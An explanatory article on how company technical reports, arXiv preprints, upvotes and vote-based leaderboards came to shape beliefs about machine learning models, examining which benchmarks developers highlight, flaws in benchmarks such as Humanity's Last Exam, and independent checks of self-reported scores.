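# How Company Technical Reports and Online Popularity Signals Shape Beliefs in Machine Learning

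## What are technical reports, preprints and upvotes, and how did they come to stand in for peer review?

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Its best-known products are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which a few companies train at great expense. Machine learning researchers, like other scientists, have long relied on peer review, in which independent experts check a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Companies now mostly skip this step for the leading models and describe them in documents that they publish themselves. Researchers often come across those documents because many people have upvoted, starred or shared them.

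*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) starts from the premise that press releases and company blog posts now largely define the state of the art, for researchers as well as the public. The study covers 139 models released in 2025 and does not measure what researchers believe, but its premise fits the route a typical claim about a new model takes.

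### Peer review at conferences

Computer science publishes mainly at conferences, whereas most sciences publish mainly in journals. The conferences have fixed deadlines and recruit other researchers as reviewers. Many use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. These conferences typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, according to Sutton and Gong (2017). Baack and colleagues estimate that prominent machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR usually publish papers five to six months after the submission deadline.

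Reviewers read the paper, question its method and comparisons, and can ask for more experiments, but they seldom rerun the paper's experiments themselves. If they reject the paper, the authors usually revise it and wait for the next conference's deadline to resubmit. Researchers call this "conference ping-pong", and it can delay very good papers as well as weak ones.

### One claim, from the company's test to a citation

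In March 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-4. The abstract of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) highlights one exam result, a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass.

The claim began as an in-house test. OpenAI took exam questions from publicly available materials and wrote separate prompts for the multiple-choice and written parts. The combined score was 298 out of 400, which OpenAI estimated to be about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, got 213, about the 10th percentile. To guard against contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training, OpenAI also ran each exam without the questions it had found in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores. These steps were sensible, but OpenAI chose all of them, from the materials to the method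 of estimating the percentile. The abstract also leaves out a result from the same table, a rating below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

Companies present results like this to the public in three kinds of document. A technical report looks like a scientific paper, with an abstract, figures and references, but the company writes it about its own model and usually publishes it without peer review. A system card, which some companies call a model card, describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI attached one to the GPT-4 report, covering risks in areas such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity. A release announcement is the press release or blog post that presents the model, and many more people read it than the report. Company staff check all three before publication. Outsiders may contribute, as when OpenAI asked experts to attack GPT-4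 to find dangerous behaviour, but the company decides what to publish.

OpenAI's report also went up on arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers. A paper posted there before or without peer review is called a preprint. Volunteers with expertise in the subject screen each submission before it appears. They check that it is in the right category and likely to interest professional researchers, and they can reject work that falls short of scholarly standards. This screening is light. A paper goes up unless a moderator finds a problem with it. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page, moderators "are not referees" and may check ten papers in about ten minutes on a typical day.

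Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and datasets, runs a page called Daily Papers, which features new papers each weekday chosen by a company curator and by users. Readers can comment on a paper, ask its authors questions, and upvote it. Hugging Face (2024) reported that the page featured more than 3,700 papers and gained over 12,000 subscribers in its first year or so. On GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, users can similarly star a project they like or want to remember. People can upvote a paper without having read it, or star a project without having run its code.

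Leaderboards based on user votes add another kind of count. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. This is a limited test of the models, because nobody checks whether the preferred answer was correct. Researchers still use the ratings. Baack and colleagues, whose paper went to a reviewed conference, chose the eleven developers in their study partly by their standing on Arena.

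Other lists use these counts too. Hugging Face's *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), an automatically generated selection of papers and models, gives each paper a heat score. It includes the technical report on GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with about 200 upvotes. The report is a company's account of its own product, but it is scored on the same scale as ordinary research papers.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a paper on the history of OpenAI's models, mentions GPT-4's top-10% bar exam result in a single clause and cites only OpenAI's report. Three years after GPT-4's release, the company's own estimate had become background knowledge without anyone outside OpenAI having to approve it.

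### How preprints became normal

Physicists and mathematicians were the first to make heavy use of arXiv, which opened in 1991. A computer science section followed in 1998, but for about ten years few computer scientists used it, and most put papers on their own web pages. Sutton and Gong searched arXiv for copies of the 82,427 papers that 63 selective computer science conferences published between 2007 and 2017. The share with a copy rose from 1% to 23% over the decade.

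Machine learning was far above that average, with more than 60% of its papers on arXiv in 2017. At ICML that year, 278 of the 427 accepted papers had a copy on arXiv, and 204 of them, nearly half the programme, had appeared there before the reviewers reached their decisions. At the main computational linguistics conference, 46% of the papers had a copy on arXiv, but only 9% had appeared there early. Sutton and Gong counted only exact title matches, so the true figures are probably a little higher. They could not see rejected papers, because most conferences keep those confidential.

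Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, traced 141,961 computer science papers first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017 to see how many eventually passed peer review. They searched publication databases for the same title and first author, then trained a language model to recognise papers whose titles had changed. About 66% had appeared in a journal, conference or other reviewed venue under the same title, and another 11% under a new one.

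The search found no reviewed version of the remaining 23%. The other 77% can't be read as the pass rate of unreviewed manuscripts, because Lin and colleagues counted everything on arXiv, including papers that authors posted after a conference had accepted them. They also found that published papers tended to have more revisions, more authors and longer reference lists than the rest, and to have publicly available code.

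So by 2017 a machine learning researcher had to read preprints to keep up. But conference reviewers would eventually read most of those papers.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 looked like one of these papers but left out some of what they normally include. It described GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. The report "contains no further details about the architecture", and OpenAI also withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons, and said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against scientific openness.

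Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company withheld details about GPT-4 mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would count for more as models became capable of serious harm. A critic quoted in the article complained that the 98-page report disclosed nothing about the training set. Researchers writing *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a survey for security specialists, had been trying to work out what kind of model powered Microsoft's Bing chatbot. It turned out to be GPT-4, and OpenAI's report confirmed some of their guesses but gave almost none of the details they needed.

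The report did describe how OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final training error from much smaller models, and how it had forecast part of the model's score on a coding test before training ended. It also disclosed that questions from one set of tests had slipped into the training data, and OpenAI dropped that set from its results. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* credits OpenAI with combining test scores, safety disclosures and plain statements of the model's limits in one document, and treats that combination as an influence on the whole industry. Both views of the report seem fair, because OpenAI told readers a good deal about how GPT-4 behaved and very little about how it had made the model. A conference reviewer would ordinarily ask for both kinds of information. It is harder to say how far other companies followed OpenAI's example and how far the same commercial pressure would have led them to publish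 similar reports anyway.

### From tables of results to trending lists

Papers with Code, a site that began in 2018 and that Facebook (now Meta) bought the following year, helped readers keep track of preprints. It linked papers to their code and collected their reported scores into leaderboards for each task. According to a count by one of its creators, which Coursera repeats, it held more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and 1,000 tasks. Readers could compare rival results in one table and go straight to the code, but this was not peer review, because the scores came largely from the papers' own authors.

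Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. Its data stayed public, and Hugging Face added a Trending Papers section to Daily Papers that links popular papers to their code. Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, has since tried to revive the idea with a new site. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, posted under the username nielz_r, Rogge explained that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that only Rogge was verifying the results for the time being. By default, the new site ranks trending papers by how quickly their code gathers GitHub stars.

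### Stricter rules at arXiv

Moderation at arXiv has come under heavy strain. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on the site's blog. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in the first eight years, then again in the next two. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the site's response.

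AI tools account for much of this, because they make papers quick to write. In October 2025 arXiv changed its practice for computer science review articles, which survey other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view. Its computer science section now takes these papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), the notice announcing the change. The Decoder, a news site on AI, explained that arXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's observation that the rise in submissions was "particularly pronounced" in computer science.

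Ordinary research papers are exempt, and companies generally post reports on their own models as research papers. So a survey that compares ten companies' reports now needs peer review before it can appear in that section, but the ten reports do not.

Gault (2026) lists further restrictions that arXiv introduced in 2026. From January, new authors needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address had been enough before. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. From 1 October, nobody could submit more than two papers in a calendar month or have more than three in progress. Submissions still rose again that month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

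Journal articles increasingly cite preprints that have not been peer reviewed. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, tracked citations from long-established journals to about three million preprints on six servers. They separated preprints that later appeared in a journal from those that had not done so within two years. At the peak in 2021, nearly one in five journal articles cited at least one preprint, and the unpublished preprints were cited about as often as the published ones.

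But in the same study, Miura and Sakata also found that journals cited preprints ten to twenty times less often than they would if authors had no preference between preprints and journal articles. The relative preference for preprints also fell by about half between 2021 and 2022. They suggest that the pandemic damaged trust in preprints, after researchers found that many COVID-19 preprints differed from the versions that journals later published. Their data come from biology and medicine, so they provide little direct evidence about machine learning, where conferences matter more than journals and preprints have a longer history of use.

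### For and against

Posting papers openly before review spreads results faster. Sutton and Gong noted in 2017 that other deep learning groups had sometimes built on an influential paper before it was presented, and that the follow-up occasionally appeared in the same conference session. Waiting for review would have delayed such follow-ups by months, or by much longer if several conferences in a row had rejected the original paper. Open posting is also fairer to people outside the big institutions. A student in a poor country can read a new result on the same day as everyone else, and can publish one without waiting for a committee.

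Preprints also allow wider scrutiny. Lin and colleagues point out that peer review gives authors comments from a handful of people over a few rounds, while anyone can criticize a preprint. The best-known success is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem. He posted the proof on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians checked it over several years, more thoroughly than referees normally could, and the three preprints have since received over 6,000 citations.

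Peer review is also a weaker filter than outsiders may suppose. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, collects examples. The paper that introduced batch normalization, a widely used training technique, gave a loosely defined explanation of why it works, which later authors repeated as established fact. The paper behind Adam, a standard training algorithm, contained a theorem with a faulty proof. Reviewers at leading conferences had accepted both papers. One of the two critics recalls that an experienced colleague gave him early advice to add equations to a paper because reviewers find them convincing. Lipton and Steinhardt are insiders who chose their examples, so their critique cannot show how common such faults are. They also say that standards of reproducibility had risen a great deal over the previous decade.

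Avasthi applies the case for openness to arXiv's new submission limits. Avasthi argues that a cap limits published science to what volunteer moderators have time to handle, even though AI tools let a person go from question to result in days.

The other side argues that if reviewers don't separate good papers from bad first, every reader has to. Most readers lack the time, which is why upvotes and trending lists are attractive. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time with poor papers, so good ones could wait days or weeks. Authors can also rush out half-finished work to claim they were first.

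Preprints also interfere with peer review. A reviewer who has seen a paper on arXiv with its authors' names can no longer judge it blind, and may find it harder to reject after watching it become popular. Some conferences have tried to limit this. PLDI, a programming languages conference, discouraged authors from promoting their preprints on social media during review.

Most of the arguments in favour are about preprints in general, and they apply only partly to company reports. Company reports do appear quickly, and anyone can read them, but outsiders can check only what has been disclosed. Perelman's readers could check his work because they had the whole proof. With GPT-4, an outsider could pay for access and give the model another bar exam, but could not confirm that OpenAI had found every exam question in the training data, because OpenAI had not disclosed what the training data were.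 Some companies have published far more than OpenAI did, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the report on its R1 model through peer review at *Nature* in 2025.

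## Which test results do companies choose to publicise?

Before a company releases a model, it tests the model on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that people use to compare models. The company puts some of the scores in the release announcement and others only in the technical report or system card, and it may never publish the rest. The announcement has the most readers, so the benchmarks a company picks for it strongly influence what outsiders know about the model.

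Baack and colleagues recorded those choices for the 139 models in their study. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, lists 231 benchmarks that the eleven developers highlighted.

### How the researchers built the dataset

The researchers picked developers by their Arena standing and their place among the notable models in Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the field. Seven of the developers are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Of the 139 models, 94 are open-weight (anyone can download the trained model), 35 are closed and 10 are fully open-source.

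For each model, the researchers read the main announcement and noted by hand every benchmark it named. They found at least one benchmark for 112 of the 139 models. They counted variants such as "Pro" and "Flash" as separate releases if the company made separate claims about them. They treated different sizes of one model as a single release, because some developers publish many sizes and others only one.

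Next, they used what each benchmark's creators had written about it to sort the benchmarks into 22 categories by the ability the creators claimed to test, such as coding, maths or work with long documents. One researcher did the sorting and the others reviewed it, so the study has no measure of how often independent annotators would have agreed.

The researchers left out technical reports and system cards because they wanted to know what companies advertise to the public. A benchmark missing from an announcement may well appear in the system card. Safety tests, for example, usually appear there, and none of the 231 benchmarks covers safety. The dataset also can't show how often companies hold back results because they look bad (selective reporting), since that would require seeing the unpublished scores.

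### Few benchmarks in common

Some developers release far more models than others. If the researchers had simply counted mentions, a benchmark that one busy company put in every announcement could have outranked one that most of the industry used. They therefore ranked benchmarks by the geometric mean of two counts:

popularity = √(number of developers that highlight it × number of releases that highlight it)

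Suppose only one company highlights a benchmark, and it does so in 16 releases. The benchmark scores √(1 × 16) = 4. If four companies highlight a different benchmark in nine releases between them, that benchmark scores √(4 × 9) = 6 and ranks higher despite having fewer mentions. The number of releases still matters, since the first benchmark would tie if its company highlighted it in 20 more releases.

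The ten most popular benchmarks, with their ranks among all developers and within each region, were these:

| Benchmark | Tasks | All | US and Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Problems from a US school maths competition | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 4 | 7 | 2 |
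| AIME 2024 | The previous year's maths competition | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real bugs to fix in software projects | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 10 | 14 | 8 |

Outside this small group, companies had few benchmarks in common. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Based on a sum of the study's figures, about 86% were used by three developers or fewer.

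Even the most highlighted benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. These percentages fit a total of 94 announcements better than 139, probably because one announcement can present several models. Whichever total is right, a reader comparing two new models would often have had to look elsewhere for a score they shared. Comparing models across regions was even harder for some abilities. For example, MMMU, which includes images, ranked second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones.

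### Innocent reasons for the differences

Some of this variety arises because the dataset includes models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and these need different tests. By the study's categories, 46 benchmarks test how well models understand images, sound or video, and 10 test how well models generate them. Baack and colleagues break down the sharing of benchmarks by region and by openness, but not by type of model, so it is hard to say how many benchmarks two ordinary chatbots released in the same month would have had in common.

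Companies also need new benchmarks to test new abilities. In 2025 they promoted AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software. All 12 benchmarks for planning such tasks came out that year, as did 7 of the 13 for using tools. Benchmarks only a few months old have had little time to be widely adopted. Over the year, a growing share of announcements included agent benchmarks, while the shares with maths, coding, and reasoning and knowledge benchmarks fell.

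Old benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, so it no longer separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compared Indian models with the world's best, but the companies behind GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models had reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500 (a set of maths problems), the benchmarks on which the Indian models did best. The missing scores were often a deliberate reporting choice and not evidence of poor results. A company may leave out a benchmark because it no longer separates the leading models, because it is expensive to run, or for marketing reasons, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Whatever the reason, smaller developers are at a disadvantage because their best results can't be compared with those of the leading models.

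Other evidence suggests that the field agrees on its benchmarks more than the 63.2% figure implies. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) used a public registry of 248 benchmarks to estimate how much influence each institution had through the benchmarks its researchers wrote. They weighted each benchmark mainly by its citations and partly by its GitHub stars. Influence was very concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89 on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one institution has everything). Cebrian and his co-authors argue that this helps comparison because a few well-known benchmarks give everyone a common reference, although it also leaves the field relying on tests that become less useful over time. The coefficient is approximate because they used a language model to identify where each author was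 based.

These results are compatible with those of Baack and colleagues if the field has a small core of famous benchmarks and many others that few companies report. The innocent reasons seem to account for most of the rarely reported benchmarks. They do less to explain why so few announcements included the core benchmarks, since most general-purpose chatbots could be tested on them.

### One benchmark under several labels

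Companies also disagreed about what the shared benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and its creators describe it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Alibaba put it under instructions in one place and under "post-training" or "text" in others. The researchers found similar inconsistencies for all the benchmarks.

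Some of these labels are probably harmless. Programming takes reasoning, and a heading such as "text" may only separate written tests from those with images. But the labels would matter a lot if reasoning and coding were distinct abilities that a reader wanted to compare.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested how distinct abilities such as reasoning and knowledge are. They ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But for capabilities, rankings from benchmarks with different labels often agreed about as well as rankings from benchmarks with the same label.

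So a company that calls a knowledge test a reasoning test may not change which models rank highest, but someone who takes the label literally learns little about reasoning in particular. The models in the experiment ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Over such a wide range, the largest models may do best on every test, which would make any two rankings look alike. Desai and colleagues also left out tasks with more than one turn, so their results don't cover the agent benchmarks that companies now favour.

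Benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning have the vaguest labels. Baack and colleagues studied the five most popular of these (GPQA Diamond, MMMU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam) and found that 74.5% of announcements highlighted at least one. Despite the broad claims, the questions lean towards science. GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology, and biology makes up 10% of it. Its creators also had a different purpose, which was to help researchers study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. For that, they wanted questions so hard that non-experts could not check the answers.

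The researchers question the construct validity of these benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what they are said to measure. The benchmark papers all distinguish knowledge from reasoning but never define the difference. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam use questions whose answers are hard to find online so that models have to reason, but an answer can be hard to find simply because the fact is obscure. The MMMU and MMLU-Pro papers also present their benchmarks as ways to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They borrow a definition from Google DeepMind researchers in which "Expert AGI" performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, though nobody has settled which adults or how many tasks.

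From this, Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks largely as "narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the researchers read the benchmark papers and the announcements but did not ask companies why they chose those benchmarks. Companies may report GPQA Diamond mainly because their rivals do. The criticism of the benchmarks themselves is better supported, since anyone can check it by reading the questions and counting the subjects they cover.

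### Benchmarks that companies make themselves

Developers had wholly or partly created about one in six of the benchmarks they used on their own models (36 of 231), and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. Of the 36, 19 (52.8%) came out in 2025, compared with 28.1% of all benchmarks in the dataset.

Baack and colleagues describe this as a growing trend, but one year of announcements is weak evidence of that. A company is most likely to promote a benchmark it has just made, so announcements from 2023 might also have featured many company benchmarks from 2023. The data on benchmark authors' affiliations have the same weakness. Among the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, 52.3% of authors worked in industry, compared with 64.5% for those published in 2025.

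A company has good reasons to write its own tests. It knows what its customers do with its models, and it can pay experts to write difficult tasks, which many university groups can't afford. But it can also choose tasks close to what it trained its model to do, and publish the benchmark when that model is ahead. Readers can't easily detect either choice from the score.

Other developers' behaviour offers some protection. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI took from a larger academic benchmark and had people check in 2024. It ranked fifth among both Western and Chinese developers, so OpenAI's competitors were willing to have their models judged on it. OpenAI later stopped using it for internal tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained the decision in a blog post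 and gave two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. The paper's auditing tool, an AI agent that reads a benchmark's instructions, answers and grading code, had flagged both tasks without access to the post.

A benchmark that only its maker uses has no such check. Baack and colleagues don't say how many of the 36 are of this kind.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case of companies promoting a disputed benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, about two-fifths of them in maths. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented it in a January preprint of the same name. The organisers, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the training-data supplier Scale AI, collected the questions from experts around the world. According to Baack and colleagues, the organisers first planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand".

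In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. According to The Decoder's report, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, this was partly because the experts who originally checked the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to confirm that the answer was right. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

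Companies kept using the benchmark after FutureHouse's review, and more than 60% of its mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that point. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark has little effect on its popularity, but the timing only partly supports this. The review came a little past the middle of the benchmark's first year, so somewhat under half of the mentions would have come afterwards if they had been spread evenly. However, companies usually take some months to adopt a new benchmark, so mentions were likely to rise in the second half of the year anyway. The figure therefore can't show whether companies would have used the benchmark even more without the review.

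They also had some grounds for carrying on, because the size of the problem was in dispute. In a revision of their paper, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of the questions overall, and to about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate, if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. Much of the gap between the two sides' figures therefore depends on how many experts have to object. The organisers also announced plans for a continually updated version. The paper passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026).

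A broader check came a month later from Alibaba, one of the eleven developers in the dataset. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final decision by their own staff. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and set aside the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some repairs dealt with ambiguous wording or missing information, and the uncertain group includes questions that the checkers lacked the expertise to settle, so these figures do not show that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

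Zhai and colleagues then ran eight leading models on both versions. Average accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected one, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Alibaba has an interest in a test on which models score better, but the result fits the earlier reviews, so the companies highlighting the original benchmark were mostly publishing scores that were too low for their models. The errors would matter most near the top of the scale. If about 15% of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

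Faults on this scale are common. Wang and colleagues ran their auditing tool on 168 benchmarks, drawn from recent releases by leading developers and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and it reported a major fault in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. The tool misses some faults and reports some that aren't real. On one benchmark whose maintainers had separately fixed 21 problems, it clearly identified 14 of them. It also flagged problems the maintainers had not listed, and experts confirmed some of these. Faults were rarest in maths, and the tool found no major ones in 60 AIME problems. The most popular benchmark of 2025 therefore belonged to one of the cleaner families, though companies don't seem to have avoided flawed benchmarks.

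### What readers do with the scores

Whether a company's choice of results misleads readers depends on how much weight they give the scores. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in or around product development, and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed in how much importance they gave to a better score.

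In research, a better score was often enough. One doctoral student said that the aim in academia was "to just push the number higher", and the leader of an AI team said that a paper would not get published if its method didn't beat the benchmark. Another student used MMLU and similar tests because everyone else did. Benchmarks that companies make famous can enter academic work this way, since researchers who need a point of comparison tend to pick one their readers already know.

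People who built products were more sceptical. A software developer had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch a product. A very bad result could end a project, but a good one only led to further testing. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. A venture capitalist who invests in AI companies said that "public benchmarking has become like propaganda".

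The interviews show that practitioners can be wary, but not how common that is. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, recommendations and social media, and nearly all the participants were men. People also like to appear careful, so they may understate how much a striking number in an announcement affects them.

Later interviews with teams building products on language models point the same way. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), several participants consulted benchmarks and leaderboards when first choosing a model, and one used Hugging Face to "narrow down my search". None reported running a large benchmark suite such as MMLU to evaluate the finished product. Instead, they tried the model themselves and collected feedback from users. Published scores matter to such teams mainly when they decide which models to try, which still gives companies a strong reason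 to choose their benchmarks carefully.

People with less technical knowledge may be easier to sway. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how the city chooses language models. Many could not tell what a leaderboard score would mean for their own project. Yet they said that seeing raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model, even over one that might work just as well in practice and fit the city's other values better. They were predicting their own behaviour, and the study did not observe their actual choices. In response to the interviews, the researchers designed a leaderboard for the city that turns the scores into ratings in plain categories.

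## Are the scores in company reports accurate, and can they be compared?

Someone who picks the highest-scoring model, as the officials in Amsterdam said they might, assumes that each company measured its own model correctly and that the scores in a table come from the same test, run in the same way. The evidence is fairly reassuring about accuracy, but much less so about whether the scores can be compared.

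### Repeating a company's test

A self-reported score is one that the model's maker measured and published. The simplest way to check it is for someone else to run the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that came second in the 2025 popularity ranking. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the published score with its own.

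| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
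| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error is a measure of how far Epoch's score might stray from the model's true accuracy by chance. For each model, Epoch divided the gap by the standard error:

z = (published score − Epoch's score) ÷ standard error

For GPT-5 this gives a z of 1.2 ÷ 2.2 = 0.55. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 59% of the time, so this gap is not evidence of exaggeration. Researchers usually take a gap seriously when chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a z of about 2 or more. The largest z among the eight was 1, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

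A test like this can catch only large exaggerations. The standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a company would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points to be flagged. Averaging across models gives a more precise estimate. For the seven models with company-published GPQA scores, the published score averages about 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1.0. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed, and this average leaves it out.

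Six of those seven companies reported the higher figure. This could be due to chance or to companies publishing the best of a few runs. Either way, the average exaggeration on this benchmark is unlikely to be more than about three points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a gap of 1.1 points is about two questions.

Epoch looked at only one benchmark, which was easy to run because multiple-choice questions leave the tester few decisions to make. Repeating a test also can't reveal whether the questions were in a model's training data, since that would raise Epoch's score as much as the company's. Training on test questions is a real concern with older benchmarks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, cites a 2024 study of two well-known sets of programming problems that found a performance gap of 32% to 62.5% between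 the problems most like the models' training data and those least like it.

Tests of AI agents leave far more decisions to the tester, but the little evidence available also suggests that company scores are accurate. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the company's own results for two earlier models beside those on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 got 52.3% in Anthropic's test and 51.8% on the leaderboard, and Claude Fable 5 got 42.0% and 44.5%. On a related set of scientific tasks, Opus 5 got 29.0% in Anthropic's test and 30.0% on the leaderboard, and Fable 5 got 24.7% and 21.4%. Anthropic's figure was higher twice and lower twice, and each gap is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic chose which comparisons to print, but readers can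 check the quoted scores against the public leaderboards.

### Looking for signs of gaming

Companies could also publish true scores that give a false impression, by training their models for particular benchmarks or by reporting only the flattering ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for traces of this. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so most models had no score on most benchmarks. To fill the gaps, they gave every model one number for capability and every benchmark one number for difficulty:

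expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

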